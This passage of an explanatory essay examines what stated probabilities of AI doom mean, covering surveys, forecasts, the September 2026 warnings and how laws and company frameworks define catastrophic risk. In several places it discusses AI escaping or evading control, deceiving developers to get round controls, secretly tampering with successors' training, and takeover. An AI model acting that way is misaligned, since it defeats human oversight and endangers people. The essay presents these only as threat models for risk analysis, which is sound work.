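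Two months later, Williams (2026) made a similar complaint about the whole movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams thinks effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too open to handing AI the future, and wants humanists to take the lead instead.

The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* had already recommended Hendrycks's essay to effective altruists as a well-informed criticism they should be ready to answer. One reader thought the essay misdescribed the movement, since effective altruists seemed almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. The reader added that utilitarians can have good reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs might feel nothing or mostly suffer, and nobody knows whether they would build a good future.

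The same reader objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion most people dislike. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied for them. Another reply criticized Eigenism, the theory Hendrycks prefers, which holds that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. The commenter worried that this could justify favouring one's own sex or race, and also said that the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about three quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

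Another reply was that wanting happy successors is a poor reason to build superintelligence now. A misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and those probably wouldn't include anyone's happiness, even its own. People who want a universe full of flourishing AIs therefore need to solve alignment first, just like people who want humans to survive. Someone answered that a misaligned AI could still be very good at making itself happy. The reply also applies only to AIs that escape control by accident, while Hendrycks's example is a utilitarian who makes an AI with exactly the intended values and releases it on purpose.

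## What a stated probability of doom measures

P(doom) is the probability that someone assigns to a terrible outcome from AI. It is a *subjective* probability, which measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. An insurer can estimate how likely a 60-year-old is to die within a year from records of many other 60-year-olds, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence.

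Subjective probabilities can still be good or bad. If a good forecaster gives a 10 percent probability to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. This test doesn't work for human extinction, because survival would be compatible with any estimate below 100 percent, and nobody would be left to check the estimate after extinction.

To compare two estimates, people need to know what each one covers. The outcome might be extinction alone or any existential catastrophe. The cause might be AI that escapes control, people who use AI as a weapon, or both, and some people include nuclear war and climate change. The deadline might be ten years away, or there might be none. The estimate might also assume that someone builds superintelligence, or allow for the possibility that nobody does. A usable statement specifies all four, as in "I think there is a 6 percent chance that AI will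 cause human extinction before 2100, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence."

### Four numbers from one set of beliefs

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion this century. If it happens, they see a 40 percent chance that people permanently lose control to AI. If people lose control, they see a 30 percent chance that everyone dies. These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts them can work out the rest, counting permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe:

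existential catastrophe: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

extinction: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

This person could honestly give any of four answers to the question "What's your p(doom)?"

| What they take the question to mean | Answer |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control, if there is an explosion | 40% |
| Permanent loss of control through an explosion | 20% |
| Extinction after loss of control, if there is an explosion | 12% |
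| Extinction through an explosion and loss of control | 6% |

All four answers cover only catastrophes that come through an intelligence explosion. If the same person thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if no explosion happens, that adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, and the total rises to 25 percent. A shorter deadline lowers the figures. If the chance of an explosion in the next ten years is only 20 percent, the 20 percent for existential catastrophe falls to 8 percent at most, and the 6 percent for extinction falls to 2.4 percent.

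Moderate disagreements about each step can produce very different results. Someone who puts the three steps at 80, 60 and 50 percent gets 24 percent for extinction. Another person who puts them at 20, 20 and 10 percent gets 0.4 percent, although neither considers any step certain or impossible. This helps explain the spread of estimates that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected, from less than 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety. The collection mostly gives one number per person and omits the event it refers to.

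Even when two people mean the same event, one may report only their own analysis while the other adjusts for what other people think. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, calculated both kinds of figure. Robins started from eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", at least one of which must be true to avoid doom, and put the chance that all eleven are false at 42.22 percent. Robins then gave this result a weight of 40 percent and gave the other 60 percent to the median estimate of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over short periods. That estimate was a 0.88 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

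0.4 × 42.22 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 17.42

A year earlier, Robins's p(doom) had been 3.38 percent. The result of the analysis of the eleven claims had risen only from 37.5 to 42.22 percent, so most of the fivefold increase came from Robins's decision to discount that result less. Robins calls the 60 percent weight largely arbitrary, and a weight of 50 percent would have given 21.55 percent. The superforecasters' figure was also for a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

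### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, roughly 15 percent, took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results three months later. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), followed in 2025.

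AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It gave each participant one of three wordings at random.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
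| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Newspapers and researchers often quote a mean of 14.4 percent, which comes from the version of the question with a 100-year limit. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this figure the "extinction risk", though the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that nobody can tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction, but mentions some evidence that the share was low.

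The second wording has the highest median, although it describes the narrowest cause. Loss of control alone should be less likely than all causes together, which include misuse of AI. Part of the explanation is that people tend to give round numbers. The median is 10 percent when 51 percent of answers are at 10 percent or above, but 5 percent when only 47 percent are. A difference of four points in that share, small enough to be chance, therefore doubled the median.

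Nearly everyone also answered a question that assumed the arrival of AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, and the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 percent. These answers were lower than those in the table, perhaps because participants also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. They should have been higher, because this category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the question assumed that the dangerous technology would arrive.

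The questions about an intelligence explosion had similar problems. The median participant saw an "even chance" that the feedback argument was broadly correct, with technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years, but only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after reaching human level. Either answer could be used as the first number in the invented chain above.

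Critics have suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts reasonably replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5 percent. This makes the survey more representative, but it also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, likewise found that many highly skilled AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas. The AI Impacts survey is therefore better evidence of how common the worry was among AI researchers than of how dangerous AI is.

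Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected an even chance that AI could do every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 percent, where it had been since 2016. Some of them may have used 5 percent to mean "unlikely but possible".

Answers to the first question depend heavily on who responds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

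### Forecasters with numerical definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids words like "doom" and "disempowerment". In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts argued with one another and revised their forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so humanity could count as extinct even if a few thousand people survived.

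According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which AI experts put at 3 percent and superforecasters at 0.38 percent.

Later events haven't settled which group to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 of the short-term forecasts that had come due by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Robins distrusts the superforecasters on AI because they gave it only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Neither result shows how well anyone can forecast extinction.

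The tournament's researchers also found that answers could depend on how they asked the question. They gave one group the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5. It adds that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI don't give lower figures than others, though they should if the high answers were just mistakes. This makes a pure misunderstanding unlikely, but it doesn't show which way of asking produces more accurate answers.

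*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's newest figures, from a regular panel it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows their median probabilities that AI would directly cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

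| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who held these views and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall chance by 2100 at 6 percent. If events the following autumn convinced the forecaster that progress will be rapid, that estimate could rise to 10 percent without any change in the forecaster's view of how dangerous AI is.

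Numerical definitions make forecasts easier to compare, but the panel's definition of catastrophe differs from existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from the loss of 800 million people, while a permanent AI takeover that killed no one wouldn't count. The choice of outcome also changes which group looks more pessimistic. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI accident or attack would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62 percent.

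### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views within two days. Critics accused the companies of exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to raise the companies' value, but Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026).

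Coxon's "could" would be true whether the probability were 1 percent or 50. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His figure has a clear outcome and a clear deadline of about 2036, some six years later than Coxon's.

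The next day Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. A constant risk of 4 percent a year would add up to only about 11.5 percent over three years, so he apparently expected the danger to grow. He thought most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence, but he gave no probability for that.

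Chivers (2026) reported this in *Semafor* under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but Christiano's numbers were for loss of control, which some or all of humanity might survive. Older and better-known estimates circulated at the same time, and they refer to still other events.

| Person | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
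| Christiano | 4% | Irreversible loss of control | One year |
| Christiano | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None reported |

The table describes Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* does. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was talking about a much broader range of outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces p(doom) as the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but it quotes Amodei on things going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included harm done by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself, so a war fought with AI weapons might qualify even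 if most people survived it. Hubinger's lower limit equals Amodei's, but Hubinger's claim is more alarming because the outcome is worse and would have to happen within ten years.

Comparing estimates with different deadlines can be just as misleading. Christiano wrote the statement because he thought the danger was now acute, but a reader who compared his 4 percent for a single year with the 46 percent that *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists for him might conclude that he had become far less worried. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), in 2023 he had mentioned an even chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of a takeover in which many or most people died. Neither of those events had to happen within a year.

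In November Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover in the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) rounded this to "about 10%" in the headline of a report for The Next Web. Taken literally, the remark is consistent with Christiano's earlier estimate of 4 percent, which is closer in ratio to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He had probably become more worried, though, since he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month and said the risk would be well above 10 percent if companies raced ahead without precautions.

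Christiano also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year unless the industry slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10 percent overall risk of takeover then means roughly a 30 percent risk once superintelligence exists. A company deciding whether to build superintelligence needs to know the 30 percent figure, though the 10 percent figure might matter more to someone planning the next year of their life.

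### Whether to state a number at all

Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who want to reduce x-risk should stop using the term "p(doom)". King considers it ambiguous because people may disagree about whether today's methods can produce human-level AI, whether superintelligence would soon follow, or how hard alignment is, and a single number doesn't show which of these they disagree about. King also thinks the number persuades nobody, because most people find explicit probabilities strange, and attaching one to a strange claim gives them two reasons to stop listening. Finally, King says some people state a high p(doom) to show that they belong to a group, and opponents use the word "doomer" to dismiss them all together.

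For a general audience, King recommends ordinary language, such as saying that we are gambling with our lives. Coxon's post used almost the same words and reached more people than any p(doom) had. But Axios thought that Hubinger's reply, which gave a number, made the warning far more explosive. The number got people's attention, but they may not have understood what Hubinger meant by it. Axios explained that 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside compared it to an aircraft's one-in-ten chance of crashing, a figure that engineers would base on tests and past flights.

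In a CNN interview that Scribner quotes, Hinton himself said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". One of King's readers concluded that the numbers are worthless, since an estimate that could be ten times too high or too low covers everything from 0 to 100 percent. Another replied that a tenfold error should be applied to the odds rather than the probability. A 10 percent probability means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1 percent, and ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53 percent. That range is still very wide, but it excludes both "practically impossible" and "almost certain", and many people in public life hold one of those two views.

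AI Impacts makes a stronger case for asking people for these estimates. People used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. That would have been very reassuring if true, but even rough guesses were enough to refute it. Governments have to guess too, because a decision to speed AI up or to regulate it depends on some view of how likely the harms are, even if nobody writes that view down.

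Writing down a probability and the reasoning behind it also lets other people find the mistakes. Because Robins had published every step, anyone could see why the first p(doom) was more than ten times lower than the analysis behind it implied. Robins had lowered the result for three reasons: earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters saw much less danger, and AI developers and government officials had raised little alarm. A year later Robins dropped the first and third reasons and gave the second less weight. A vaguer claim, such as "AI is risky," would not have needed correcting. The two decimal places in the estimate add no useful information, however. Christiano described his own figures more modestly, as "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and roughly how big he thought the problem was, not the output of a precise model.

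Even a carefully stated p(doom) isn't enough to decide whether to build the AI. Another of King's readers imagined a 5 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe and a 15 percent chance that it prevents one that people or nature would otherwise have caused. With those numbers, building AI makes humanity safer overall, but waiting to build it more carefully might be safer still.

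## How catastrophic-risk language draws its lines

Some forecasters reserve the word "catastrophe" for the death of a tenth of humanity, a much higher threshold than lawmakers use. Under California law, an AI model can pose a "catastrophic risk" if it might help to kill or seriously injure 51 people. "Catastrophe" in a company's risk report and in a LessWrong post about x-risk may therefore refer to events that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million.

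### Global catastrophic risk

The closest term to "existential risk" is "global catastrophic risk", which means a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used it as the title of the 2008 book that contains Yudkowsky's two chapters. The newer term covers both global disasters that people could recover from and those they could not, which Bostrom's 2002 grid put in separate cells.

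Bostrom and Ćirković gave only rough bounds for a global catastrophe. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's web page about their book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if some part of the world escapes it. They saw no need for an exact line between these bounds, although the upper one is a thousand times the lower.

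COVID-19 caused roughly seven million confirmed deaths, which falls in the undefined range, but its true death toll was probably above 20 million and it cost more than $10 trillion, so it seems to qualify. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of humanity, which is far above the upper bound but not enough to meet the forecasters' definition.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a fixed sum means less as the world gets richer. World output had grown about two and a half times in twenty years, so a $10 trillion loss would have been about two and a half times as large a share of output at the start of that period. The bounds also have no time limit, and many of history's deadliest disasters were spread over years or decades.

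The vagueness does little harm to the category's original purpose of helping people study different dangers together. Asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars would all fill the atmosphere with soot or dust and change the climate. Research on how to grow food without much sunlight could help after any such disaster, whether it threatened ten million people or everyone.

### A US law that has both terms

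Congress defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke quotes the Act's definition of existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back" human civilisation at the global scale. Neither definition has a threshold in deaths or money.

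American law therefore uses "existential risk" in the narrow sense that Gowers and Critch prefer. Under this Act, a permanent tyranny can only be a global catastrophic risk, in the same category as a disaster from which the world recovers in ten years. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises the Senate version's definition of that category as events able to "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. Congress probably changed little by dropping "destroy", since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it.

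The Act assigns duties to the government, not to companies. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must assess severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden severe changes in climate, and risks from emerging technologies. AI falls under the last category. Officials can work with a vague definition because no company needs it to determine whether it has broken the law.

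### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws that impose duties on AI companies need more exact definitions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

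The harm must also arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

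These conditions exclude a lot. The clause on cyberattacks covers a two-billion-dollar attack that an AI runs alone, but not one that causes the same losses while criminals closely direct the AI at every stage, because then people are supervising it.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced it with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's list of dangerous conduct, as described in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The official text from the New York State Senate now has "more than fifty people". New York seems to have cared more about matching California than about the exact number. The governor signed the amendment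 on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The same thresholds may become federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that the draft defined a catastrophe as more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage. Critics mostly objected to other parts of the draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

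By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Under MONITOR, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of a dangerous model matters more in such a system than under SB 53, where a company that identifies a catastrophic risk mainly has to describe it and explain what it is doing about it. A regulator that can block a model has to decide whether the risk is bad enough to keep the model off the market.

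OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Unlike California, it doesn't mention serious injuries, and it gives these numbers only as an example of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If an attack did $50 billion of damage without killing or injuring anyone, the damage would be fifty times the first document's dollar figure but still below the second's.

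OpenAI set the higher bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention. The bar may change again, since the company was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

| Source of the threshold | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
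| New York before the amendment | Critical harm | 100 or more dead | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's safety policy | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million dead | Somewhere between $10 billion and $10 trillion |
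| Forecasting Research Institute | Catastrophe | More than 10 percent of humanity dead within five years | None |

Even an earthquake that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too small would have 200 times California's number of deaths and ten times its damage.

### Definitions without a number

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. An AI that changed the result of an election by deceiving voters could therefore pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone.

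The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework has the same four categories and uses "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses the term in one sense in its own policy and in another for legal purposes, and its draft bill used the legal sense.

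The policy sets a different standard for each danger. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the standard is events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. For misaligned AI, it is sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This second standard is close to how Greaves thinks about expected value. Suppose an AI secretly tampers with the training of its successors and the chance of extinction rises from 5 to 15 percent. If extinction is assigned a value of zero, the future has lost about a tenth of its expected value, even though nobody has been hurt yet. That loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, but anyone who wants to reduce x-risk would want to prevent the tampering.

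The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for some thirty governments, also sets no minimum death toll for loss of control of AI. The 2025 edition defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That is closer to permanence than the wording in California's law, which refers to a model evading its user's control, something that could last only an afternoon.

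### Six events

The table applies five of these definitions to the same events. It assumes that AI contributed to each event in one of the ways California lists, and that any deaths or damage came from a single incident. The "US law" column uses the 2022 Act's definition of existential risk, and the last column uses Bostrom's.

| Event | Global catastrophe | California and New York | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Existential in US law | Existential catastrophe |
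|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack does $2 billion of damage | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills 10% of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A war kills 99% of people, and humanity recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A dictatorship rules the world permanently | Probably | Not in itself | Not in itself | No | Yes |
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans live well but keep only the Solar System | No | Not in itself | Not in itself | No | Yes |

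California's definition and Bostrom's agree only about extinction. California's is based on how much an incident harms people and property, while Bostrom's is based on what humanity can still become afterwards. In Bostrom's view, a war that kills 99 percent of people is far less bad than one that kills everyone, whereas California's law puts the first war in the same category as a cyberattack that kills nobody.

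"Not in itself" means the outcome alone isn't enough. If the dictator's AI escaped control and killed 51 people during the takeover, those deaths would count. A bloodless takeover might still count if an AI stole enough property. But the permanence of the regime adds nothing to the total, and neither do the galaxies in the Solar System case, since nobody owns them.

Writers usually treat existential risks as the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk. The Solar System case doesn't fit this classification. People there might be healthier and happier than anyone alive today, so it's hard to find serious damage to human well-being. The loss is the good things that humanity will never have. Anyone who finds it odd to call this a catastrophe is relying on something like the 2008 definition.

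Whether the war counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "recovers" means. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who criticised the money thresholds found people using the word for anything from rebuilding industry to regaining a space programme capable of settling other worlds. If the survivors rebuilt comfortable cities but had used up the resources they needed to go further, Bostrom would probably still call the war an existential catastrophe. A rebuilt civilisation might also collapse again. The other definitions avoid this problem because they depend only on the number of dead.

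Anthropic's wording, read plainly, would probably include everything in the table except the cyberattack. It covers existential threats as well as global upheaval, though Anthropic may not have had distant galaxies in mind. The EU's definition could include the cyberattack too, if the damage spread widely enough.

### Slow, lawful and obedient

The table's assumptions overstate how much California's law covers, because most of the slower routes to existential catastrophe involve no single incident. If companies gradually replace their workers and managers with AI until people have no influence left, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, each step may be legal, and the process may never cause 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. In Kasirzadeh's story of accumulating damage, the law would cover the final cyberattacks but not the decades of distrust and inequality that made them so destructive.

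A takeover by people who control an obedient AI also mostly falls outside the definition. The AI does what its users want, so it isn't evading their control, and as long as they supervise it, the clause about unsupervised crimes doesn't apply. The takeover would meet the definition only if they used the AI to make a weapon of mass destruction. SB 53 also expressly excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a government that changed the law before seizing permanent power might never pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. This exclusion leaves out one of the dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider most serious, though a state could hardly police the federal government anyway.

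The law's reporting rules have a narrower gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But if a model escaped without deceiving anyone and hurt nobody at first, none of these provisions clearly requires a report. For someone worried about a misaligned superintelligence, that escape could be the point at which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

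### What a court can count

Lawmakers have good reasons to define catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Expert witnesses can help a judge determine whether a model could plausibly help kill more than 50 people. If "catastrophic" instead meant a permanent loss of humanity's potential, a court enforcing this rule might first have to decide what that potential is, how much of it has to be lost, and whether a future full of happy AIs would preserve it. Philosophers have argued over these questions for more than twenty years.

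OpenAI's safety policy also requires dangers to be measurable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, and it puts less well understood risks into separate research categories. "Irreversible" is a much weaker condition than Bostrom's "permanent", because any death is irreversible, while Bostrom requires an irreversible loss for humanity as a whole.

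People can also learn from events near California's threshold. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which companies and lawmakers can use to correct their mistakes. An existential catastrophe leaves either no survivors to learn from it or no way to apply what they learn. How useful the smaller incidents are depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to an AI that could take over, which is the question in the old dispute about the first critical try.

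SB 53's low threshold also covers extinction, because any AI that could kill everyone through one of the listed kinds of conduct could also kill 51 people. Its developer therefore has to assess and publish the risk. But the law doesn't require the developer to say how far the harm could exceed the threshold. Suppose a company reports a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. The expected number of deaths is 0.06 if the catastrophe would kill 60 people and 8.2 million if it would kill all 8.2 billion, not counting future generations. The law allows companies to separate these cases with several tiers of thresholds, but a company could also comply with a single threshold at 51 people.

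The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also likely to stay the same for some time. Each year a state department must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers need updating, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Loss of control and AI that improves itself

Loss of control appears in most of these texts. California's legislature named it alongside hacking and biological attacks when it explained why the law was necessary, and New York's amended definition also covers models that evade control. The 2022 Act's list of hazards does not name loss of control or self-improving AI, though both could fall under its category of threats from emerging technologies.

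Self-improving AI appears much less often. SB 53 doesn't mention it, but does cover companies' internal use of their models, which is where an intelligence explosion would probably begin. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of this use, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight, and regularly send the state a confidential summary. If AI research accelerated inside a company before it released anything, these summaries might be the state's first sign of it.

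OpenAI's safety policy tracks AI self-improvement as a separate danger, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The company's governance framework lists self-improvement among the causes of loss of control and describes three levels of capability. At the highest level, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can gain resources even when people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory but makes an exception for self-improvement.

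Anthropic comes closest to a numerical definition of the start of an intelligence explosion. Its threshold is met if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubled speed means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, they would increase it 81-fold at the doubled rate.

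METR estimated in October that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is right at this line. The estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR's range was wide and the two use different baselines. METR compared against one recent period, while Anthropic compares against the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI.

Anthropic's main stated concern is international security and sudden shifts in the balance of power. Automated AI research could also make all the other dangers in the policy arrive very quickly. A rationalist would recognise this mechanism from Good and Yudkowsky, but Anthropic treats it as a reason for stronger security, monitoring and outside review. Crossing the threshold is a warning about what a model can do, and it doesn't require that any harm has occurred.

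### Should people say "catastrophic" instead?

Some people who worry about existential risk would rather talk about catastrophes. One LessWrong writer often prefers the phrase "catastrophe avoidance" because it sounds much more plausible. The phrase also avoids both the argument about whether AI would kill everyone and the confusion between "existential" and "extinction". The writer admits that people might then underestimate the danger.

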